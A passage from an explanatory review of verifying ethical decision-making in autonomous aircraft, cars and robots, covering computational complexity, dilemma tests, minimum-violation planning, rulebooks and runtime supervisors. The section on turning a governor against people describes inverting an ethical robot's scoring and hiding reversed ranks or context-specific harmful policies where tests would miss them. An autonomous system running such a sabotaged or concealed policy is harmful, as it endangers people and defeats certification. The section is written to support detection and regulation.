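
Checking a plan against deontology is easy because the program examines each action only once. "Polynomial time" means the computing time grows at a manageable rate as the plan gets longer.

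For utilitarianism, the program has to check that no plan could reach a better outcome. Lindner and colleagues proved that this is as hard as planning. They take any planning problem and add two rewards of equal value. The agent can collect one immediately, but the other only after solving the original problem. Collecting just the immediate reward is permissible only if the original problem has no solution. A program that could check whether this one-step plan is permissible could therefore determine whether any planning problem has a solution, a task known to be PSPACE-complete.

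The co-NP-complete checks are hard because causes can combine. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Removing either light alone leaves the object visible, so only removing both shows that lighting the room was a means to the goal. To prove that a plan does no harm, a program may have to check what happens when each possible set of actions is left out, and a plan with 20 actions has more than a million such sets. Showing that a plan is not permissible can be much quicker, since one suitable set is enough.

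These results describe the worst case, and emergency plans are usually short. A plan with three actions has only eight sets of actions to try, so an aircraft could probably check whether a short plan does harm. Utilitarianism and Asimov's first law are less practical because they require a search through all possible plans, even when the plan being judged is short.

Lindner and colleagues regard the 2016 version of Dennis and colleagues' work as judging plans by their consequences, and note that it does not distinguish causing harm from using harm as a means. Because Ethan does not count victims, it would not even prefer saving the five people in the trolley problems.

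A developer could add a concern called "using a person as a means". But the planner would then have to detect such violations, and the answer could depend on how the developer described the facts. Lindner and colleagues represent the man's fate as a single fact, "dead on the track". The same change that repaired the smart home would split this into separate facts for being on the track and being dead. His body would then stop the tram, his death would be a side effect, and the rule against instrumental harm would permit the push.

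### Dilemmas without an agreed answer

People disagree about many trolley problems, and Dennis and Fisher note that small changes in the description can greatly change people's judgements. If nobody can say what the correct answer is, no test can show that a program gives it, but an assessor can still test whether the program's answers are consistent with one another.

Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024), propose 15 formal properties for comparing ethical principles, seven of them adapted from the theory of voting and collective choice. One is that removing a plan from the list should not make another, permissible plan impermissible. This is a good test for an agent that ranks plans. The plan order on Dennis's slide fails it because that order can produce a cycle. In the example of a cycle, the agent chose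 C from the list A, B, C. If A, which it rejected, is removed, the agent chooses B instead. The count order passes the test because removing a plan does not change how the others compare.

Another property is that at least one plan is permissible whenever any plans exist. Of the five principles that Limarga and colleagues examined, only utilitarianism has it. In their example, a robot in a burning office building can evacuate the employees, put out the fire or call the fire department. The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the longer the fire burns, the more it damages the building. If the robot must avoid each harm that some plan could avoid, no plan is permissible, because the building is damaged if the robot evacuates people first and people are injured if it does anything else first.

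Limarga and colleagues suggest that such cases are what people mean by an ethical dilemma, so an empty answer can be reasonable. But an aircraft has to do something, so it cannot use an empty answer. If the robot considers safety first and the building second, it evacuates the employees and then puts out the fire. A ranking resolves the dilemma in the same way, but someone has to decide what comes first.

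An assessor can also check whether irrelevant differences change the system's choice. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) reports that the German transport ministry planned a basic ethical policy for self-driving cars. Cars would have to damage property rather than injure people, and they could not classify people by characteristics such as age or size. To test the second rule, an assessor could run the same scenario with a child and then with an adult. The car should make the same choice both times. The assessor can run this test without deciding what that choice should be.

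Another proposal is the *ethical Turing test*, in which a machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas. As Dyoub and Lisi describe it, the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. The test could reveal a badly mistaken ranking, but a machine might score highly despite giving one disastrous answer. On a disputed dilemma, the result also depends on which ethicist takes part.

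A deeper objection is that verification gives a disputed ranking undeserved authority. Charisi and colleagues warn that choosing a set of principles for a machine settles old philosophical disputes in an ad hoc way. When a mathematical proof accompanies that choice, a regulator or passenger may think it also proves the principles right. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues share part of this worry. They ask whose ethics a system captures and who is left out of the consultation, and they warn that people may see their work as a complete solution.

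Drechsler and Plump reply that writing down the priorities makes disagreements explicit and lets people test their consequences, but that a formal model should not be confused with a proof of "the correct ethics". Suppose two regulators disagree about whether hitting a manned aircraft is worse than hitting a person on the ground. In the brake-failure scenario, their rankings lead to different choices only if the left turn is blocked, so the regulators can concentrate on that case.

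The reply is convincing to people who read the ranking. Leaving the ranking out would not avoid the choice, because an aircraft that always rolls straight on also puts some people at risk instead of others. But most people will see only the word "verified", so a manufacturer should publish the ranking with the proof and state who approved it.

### Turning a governor against people

Someone can also make a ranking wrong on purpose. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that a small change is enough to make a helpful robot harmful. The experiment used two NAO robots, one playing a human and the other its assistant. The arena had a correct button and an incorrect one, and only the assistant knew which was which. It could go to either button, point to either button or do nothing.

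About once a second, the assistant predicted where each action would leave both robots. It then gave each of them a score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted final distance from the incorrect button. The score is about 0.08 at the incorrect button and almost 1 a metre away from it. Vanderelst and Winfield changed a single line of code, which determined how these scores affected the choice of action:

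| Version | What the robot maximises | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Does not interfere | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the incorrect button | Does nothing |

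All three versions used the same predictions. A robot that can predict what will harm someone has the information it needs to cause that harm, so better predictions make an inverted robot more dangerous.

Someone could invert Ethan by reversing either the comparison or the ranks. With a reversed comparison, the agent always picks the worst plan on the list. That fault is fairly easy to notice, because the aircraft would land among people even with an empty field available. An agent with reversed ranks would still choose the empty field, since landing there violates nothing, and it would fly normally as long as its ordinary plans worked. The fault would appear only when every remaining plan did some harm, which might not happen in years of test flights.

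A harmful policy could also go unnoticed if it applied only in certain contexts, such as near a particular airport. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could equally produce unethical behaviour in chosen contexts. An assessor could find such a policy by using AJPF to search every combination of contexts, but only if they had the complete program.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical defence in which a robot has to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker and conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation. An aircraft would have to run the check before take-off, because shutting down in flight would be dangerous.

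Charisi and colleagues propose that manufacturers store a robot's ethical rules in a standard, tamper-protected format that regulators can read. They also propose an "ethical black box", similar to a flight recorder, that logs the governor's internal state to help investigators after an accident. To find reversed ranks before an accident, an assessor could run the two-plan cases on the policy installed in the aircraft, not just the copy the manufacturer submitted for certification.

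## Other ways to guarantee the smallest violation

Ethan's guarantee covers only the plans on the agent's list. A builder who finds this too weak can have the machine search directly for the least bad movement. Other designs put a supervisor over a learned controller, write each exception into the rules, or add a moral constraint to the machine's planning model. These methods differ most in what they do when every available action breaks a rule.

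### Searching for the path that breaks the rules least

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) explains that programs that derive a robot's movements from a formal specification normally report failure if no movements satisfy it, which doesn't help a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. *Minimum-violation planning* instead looks for a path that reaches the destination while breaking the rules as little as possible. In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013) presented an algorithm that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, and for the shortest possible time.

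That algorithm worked on a fixed set of states. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extended it to vehicles that move continuously. They measure most violations by time. A path's *level of unsafety* for a rule is the least time that must be cut from the path for the rest to obey the rule, multiplied by the rule's weight. Crossing a lane line instead adds a fixed amount each time.

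The rules fall into priority classes. The planner adds up the levels within each class and compares paths class by class, starting with the most important. If two paths tie in every class, it chooses the quicker one.

Weights within a class can change the route. In one simulation, two obstacles blocked the car's lane. At first the planner penalised only the time spent driving in the wrong direction, so the car returned to its own lane between the obstacles. Then the researchers added a rule against crossing the dotted centre line, with a weight of 10. The car stayed in the wrong lane until it passed both obstacles, because that path's level was 84.1, lower than the earlier path's 87.4.

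The planner picks random positions, links each to its neighbours with curves the vehicle can follow, and keeps the least violating route it has found. Reyes Castro and colleagues proved that, with probability one, this route converges to the best one as the number of positions grows without limit. The route found in a fixed time may still be poor. In another simulation, the planner's route after 60 seconds had a level of 28.3 in the lowest class. After 120 seconds it had found a much longer route with a level of 1.6. An aircraft that had to choose within 20 seconds would have to fly whatever route the planner had found by then.

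The researchers also ran the planner on a golf cart in Singapore at about 10 km/h. The cart used the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car and then returned to its own.

Reyes Castro and colleagues assume that some path reaches the destination, and their planner will break any rule on its list to get there, including the rule against driving on the pavement. Only physical obstacles are off limits, and if they block every path, the planner cannot produce a plan. An Ethan agent can give up its mission because its ranking gives no weight to arrival. A developer could get a similar result with Reyes Castro and colleagues' planner by adding safe stopping places to the list of acceptable destinations.

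*Minimum-Violation Traffic Management for Urban Air Mobility* applies the idea to "vertihubs", control centres that are each responsible for the safety of every vehicle in their airspace.

### Rulebooks with gaps in the ranking

The self-driving car company nuTonomy used a more flexible ranking. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives each outcome a number, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. Ethan counts a collision as one violation at any speed. A rule in a rulebook might instead measure the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies, so that a car brakes hard even when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

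The formalism has "no concept of infeasibility". It compares outcomes even when all of them are bad, so it needs no special treatment for cases where none complies with the rules.

A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with priorities between some or all of them. The comparison works like Lang's rule for incomplete rankings, but uses degrees of violation. A worse violation of one rule is acceptable only if it comes with a lesser violation of a more important one. For example, a car approaching a stopped vehicle might have to pass too close to it or cross the lane line. If the rulebook does not rank clearance against lane keeping, neither path is better, and the manufacturer may choose. Developers add priorities until the ranking is complete enough for a planner to use.

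Censi and colleagues proved that three kinds of change never reverse a strict preference that the rulebook already contains:

- adding a priority between two rules
- merging rules of equal rank, for example into a weighted sum
- adding a new rule below all the others

A regulator could therefore set the most important priorities and let manufacturers choose the rest. Adding a higher-priority rule can change earlier verdicts, so a developer would have to repeat the scenario tests. This matters because rulebooks grow. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

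In one experiment, the planner received false data showing two vehicles that had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. At 9.5 metres per second, with limited braking, the car needed about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. This rulebook put avoiding fault ahead of reducing impact speed, which a regulator might well reject.

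A rulebook specifies behaviour but does not guarantee it. Censi and colleagues treat the planner as a black box, so a manufacturer would need separate evidence that the planner finds the best path.

### When a weighted sum gives the same ranking

Many optimisation programs minimise a single number, which tempts developers to replace ranks with weights. For yes/no concerns like Ethan's, a weighted sum can reproduce the count order exactly. If no rank contains more than m concerns, it is enough to give each concern of rank i the weight

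w_i = (m + 1)^(i − 1)

and add up the weights of the concerns that a plan violates.

To see why, take two plans and find the worst rank i at which their counts differ. The plan with more violations there has at least (m + 1)^(i − 1) extra in its total. The other plan can make up the difference only at lower ranks, with at most m violations at each:

m × [1 + (m + 1) + … + (m + 1)^(i − 2)] = (m + 1)^(i − 1) − 1

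This is always 1 too small, so the totals rank the plans in the same order as the counts do. The total is the count vector read as a number in base m + 1.

The low-fuel policy has one concern at each of five ranks, so m = 1 and the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The last column below uses the ranks as weights instead.

| Plan | Counts, ranks 5 to 1 | Total with weights 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | Total with weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
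|---|---|---|---|
| Empty public road | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 10 | 6 |
| Field with power lines | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 15 | 10 |
| Field with people | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 18 | 7 |

With either set of weights, the aircraft chooses the road. If it cannot reach the road, with the smaller weights it goes into the field with people, because the four lesser violations among the power lines add up to more than the graver one in the field. Tests would miss this if the road were always available.

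The right weights also depend on how many concerns share a rank. The intruder policy has two at rank 2, both rules of the air, so m = 2 and the weights for ranks 1 to 4 are 1, 3, 9 and 27. With powers of two, a plan that broke both rules would score 2 + 2 = 4, the same as a plan that risked hitting an object on the ground. A developer who adds a concern to a policy may therefore have to recalculate every weight.

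*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives each rule both a place in a hierarchy and a weight. The hierarchy can express the strict priorities, so the weights don't have to.

Fixed weights cannot always reproduce a strict ranking of rules when violations vary continuously. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, compare two paths with violation scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where the first number belongs to the more important rule. A strict ranking picks the first path because its first score is lower by 0.001. For a weighted sum to agree, the first weight would have to be more than 98,000 times the second. A smaller difference in the first score would require an even larger weight, so no fixed weights cover every case. Because the two approaches can pick different paths, choosing between them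 is a policy decision. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), weighted approaches correspond to rules of equal importance, and strict comparison corresponds to a complete ranking.

Halder and colleagues avoid the problem by grouping costs into levels. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might fall in the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h in a higher one. The planner can then store the levels for all the rules in a single number, with a separate group of binary digits for each rule.

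In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision matters most, then making progress, then staying in the lane. These rules have 1, 6 and 3 levels of violation, which fit into one, three and two binary digits. The best path has levels (0, 1, 1), or 000101 in binary, for a total of 5. A path that stays in the lane but makes little progress has levels (0, 5, 0) and a total of 20, and one that ends in a collision has levels (1, 4, 0) and a total of 48.

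If two paths violate the top rule to slightly different degrees but fall within the same level, the lower rules determine which is chosen, and it may be the one that violates the top rule more. This is harmless when the paths differ by half a kilometre per hour of speeding, but a developer should set the levels for collisions much more carefully.

### Two planners from 2026

Halder and colleagues place their planner in a sequence that resembles Ethan's fallback. An ordinary planner first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If it fails, another program may try to repair the path. If no compliant path has been found by then, the minimum-violation planner searches for the least bad one. A human operator or an automated check should approve the result. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

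This condition for breaking the rules is closer to "no compliant plan left" than Ethan's, because the planner searches for a compliant path instead of relying on a fixed library. But a failed search does not prove that no such path exists, unless the planner is guaranteed to find one whenever one exists. The last step also assumes that the car can still avoid a collision, but in the brake-failure scenario all three routes carried some risk of collision.

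In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave up strict priority among rules to gain speed. Their controller plans three seconds ahead, ten times a second. It sorts nine families of driving rules into four tiers (safety, regulations, comfort and efficiency) and penalises the square of each violation, with weights from 100 million down to 1.

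Squaring makes the penalty for small violations very low. A violation of 0.0001 in the top tier adds a penalty of 10⁸ × 0.0001² = 1, the same as a violation of 1 in the bottom tier. The researchers accept this because the squared penalty made their solver much more reliable, and they describe the result as a "priority bias", not a guarantee. Even collision avoidance is a soft constraint, and only the limits on speed, steering and acceleration are absolute.

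In simulations of 150 traffic scenarios recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, the controller's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. But compliance with speed limits fell by 2.3 points, and compliance with the rule to stay on the drivable surface fell by 2.1, mostly in the hardest scenarios, where priorities matter most. Twelve of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including stopping at stop signs, had no term of their own in the controller.

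Computing time is another weak point. A typical calculation took 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. When the solver was limited to 90 milliseconds, the slowest calculation took 104 milliseconds, and the car had to use an unfinished solution in about 12% of cases. Hajieghrary and colleagues do not claim that the controller is formally safe. Its main advantage for an assessor is that it logs how far it relaxed each constraint in every cycle.

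### Supervisors for learned controllers

Many newer machines learn their behaviour by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The resulting controller has no plan library to inspect, but a developer can put a verifiable program between the controller and the machine.

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori built a supervisor that uses a theorem prover to work out which actions comply with a written set of norms. The controller chooses among those actions. If none complies, the supervisor permits the one that violates the norms least. They tested it on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the norms forbid the player to eat ghosts.

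Such a supervisor combines Arkin's veto with a fallback like Ethan's. Like the consequence engine, it looks only one action ahead, so an aircraft could obey every rule while flying into a narrow valley and then be unable to avoid oncoming traffic without breaking one. Longer plans, annotated for the whole manoeuvre, reduce this risk.

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), Krasowski and Althoff translated rules from the international collision regulations for ships into temporal logic and let a learned controller choose only from actions verified to comply. In simulated encounters, the ship always obeyed the formalised rules and never collided. The design has a separate emergency mode for situations that this restriction does not cover.

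An emergency mode that aims only to avoid a collision fits the regulations, which allow breaking the rules to escape immediate danger. It is also easier to verify and explain than a ranking of harms. But it would not be enough in the brake-failure scenario, where every route risks a collision, so the emergency mode would need its own ranking.

### Rules with "unless" clauses

Some developers prefer to decide the exceptions in advance. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they cover, have a default instruction followed by "unless" clauses. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes SLEEC@run.time, which applies these rules while a robot is working. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions such as "the user is asleep". An enforcer looks up what the rules require, and its instructions override the robot's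 planned tasks.

One rule covers a care robot that leads a patient through exercises. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, with these exceptions:

1. *Unless* the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case the robot encourages them.
2. *Unless* it has already encouraged them, in which case it asks on its screen how they want to continue.
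3. *Unless* the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The clauses are nested, not ranked by priority, even though the most serious comes last. The enforcer checks their conditions in order and stops at the first one that is false. If a patient completes every repetition and then feels severe pain, the condition in clause 1 is false, so the enforcer never reaches clause 3 and the robot shows the next exercise. The researchers acknowledge that the robot's ordinary program should handle severe physical problems. A robot that relied on the rule alone would be dangerous, whereas an agent with ranked concerns would consider harm to the patient in every comparison.

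The researchers ran 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, and the enforcer gave the expected instruction every time. These tests could not have revealed the problem with the patient in pain, because the researchers derived the expected answers from the same nested reading of the rules.

The system added 76 milliseconds to each response on average and 104 at most, but evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that. In tests with artificial rulebooks, the evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Rulebooks with around 300 clauses could still take less than 300 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most care robots and probably for many aircraft decisions.

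SLEEC rules specify what the robot must do, so the enforcer has no measure of how bad a violation is. If the robot cannot carry out an instruction, or no rule covers the situation, the enforcer cannot search for the least bad alternative. A developer can write a fallback into a rule. For example, one rule requires the robot to wake a sleeping patient gently within five minutes and otherwise alert a nurse. The humanoid robot in the demonstration did not yet support such time limits.

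### Planning under a moral constraint

The remaining method keeps ethics separate from the machine's task. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, describe the task as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions, the probability of each result and the reward for it. A *policy* in this sense specifies an action for every state. The program solves

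maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

where V(π) is the expected reward of policy π, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies a chosen moral principle. The principle could be a list of forbidden states, for instance. When an autonomous car merges into another lane, a utilitarian principle might require it to minimise the total driving time of everyone involved, not just its own.

Any policy the program returns satisfies the principle under the model. A large reward cannot override the principle, as it could if the developer merely subtracted a penalty for unethical behaviour. Nashed and colleagues also calculate a "price of morality", the largest loss of expected reward that following the principle causes in any state. An operator could use it to compare the losses from two proposed rules before adopting either.

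If no policy satisfies the principle, the system is "unrealizable" and the program returns nothing. Because the program covers every state in the model, a developer can find this out before the machine is put into service. But an aircraft that could reach a state where every action does harm might be left with no policy, even for ordinary flight.

A developer could repair this by adding the concerns one at a time, from the worst rank down, and keeping each one only if some policy satisfies it together with those already kept. Halder and colleagues describe the general form of this method, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each priority. Applied to the three landing sites in the low-fuel scenario, it works like this:

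| Concern added | Plans that satisfy it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colliding with people (rank 5) | Road, power lines | Keep it and rule out the field with people |
| Damaging infrastructure (4) | None of those left | Drop it |
| Colliding with objects on the ground (3) | Road | Keep it and rule out the power lines |
| Breaking the 500-foot rule (2) | None of those left | Drop it |
| Damaging own aircraft (1) | Road | Keep it |

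The aircraft lands on the road, as it would under Ethan. When each rank has only one concern, this procedure always agrees with the count order. Any policies left at the end are ethically tied, so the program can choose the one with the highest reward.

Dropping concerns from the bottom until a solution appears would be simpler but would give a worse result. The program would have to drop ranks 1 to 4 before it found a solution, and it would then have no basis for choosing the road over the power lines.

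### Choosing a method

A plan-selecting agent suits machines that need only a few distinct manoeuvres in an emergency, because a model checker can then test every combination of annotations. When the result depends on exact distances, such as how far a car must cross a line, a minimum-violation planner will usually find a better option than any on a fixed list.

The two approaches also work well together. Ethan's prototype had no general planner, and a minimum-violation planner could fill that gap. For each set of concerns, the agent could request the best path that violates only those concerns. Four concerns give 16 sets, which is manageable if each search is fast. The planner would not need the ranks, and AJPF could still check the final choice.

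A supervisor is the practical option for a learned controller because it does not require a proof about the controller. "Unless" clauses are best for exceptions that people can foresee and describe, as in much of a care robot's work. A moral constraint suits a machine that can always do something harmless, such as stop.

| Method | What it guarantees | Model the guarantee depends on | If no compliant action exists |
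|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-selecting agent (Ethan) | The agent chooses the least bad plan on its list | The agent's beliefs and the planner's annotations | Chooses the least bad plan |
| Minimum-violation planner (Reyes Castro and colleagues) | The path converges to the least violating one as the search continues | The vehicle's motion and a map | Returns the least violating path it has found, if any path reaches the destination |
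| Weighted controller (Hajieghrary and colleagues) | Physical limits hold, but priorities are only a bias | The vehicle's motion and predicted traffic | Relaxes rules, usually the less important ones |
| Normative supervisor | Each action complies if a compliant one exists | The written norms and the current situation | Permits the least violating action |
| Ship controller with an emergency mode | The ship chooses only verified actions in normal operation | The formalised rules and predicted ship movements | Switches to the emergency mode |
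| SLEEC@run.time | The enforcer issues the instruction that the rules require | The monitored conditions and the written clauses | Uses a substitute instruction if someone has written one |
| Decision model with a moral constraint | The whole policy satisfies the principle | States, probabilities and rewards | Returns no policy unless the developer relaxes the principle |
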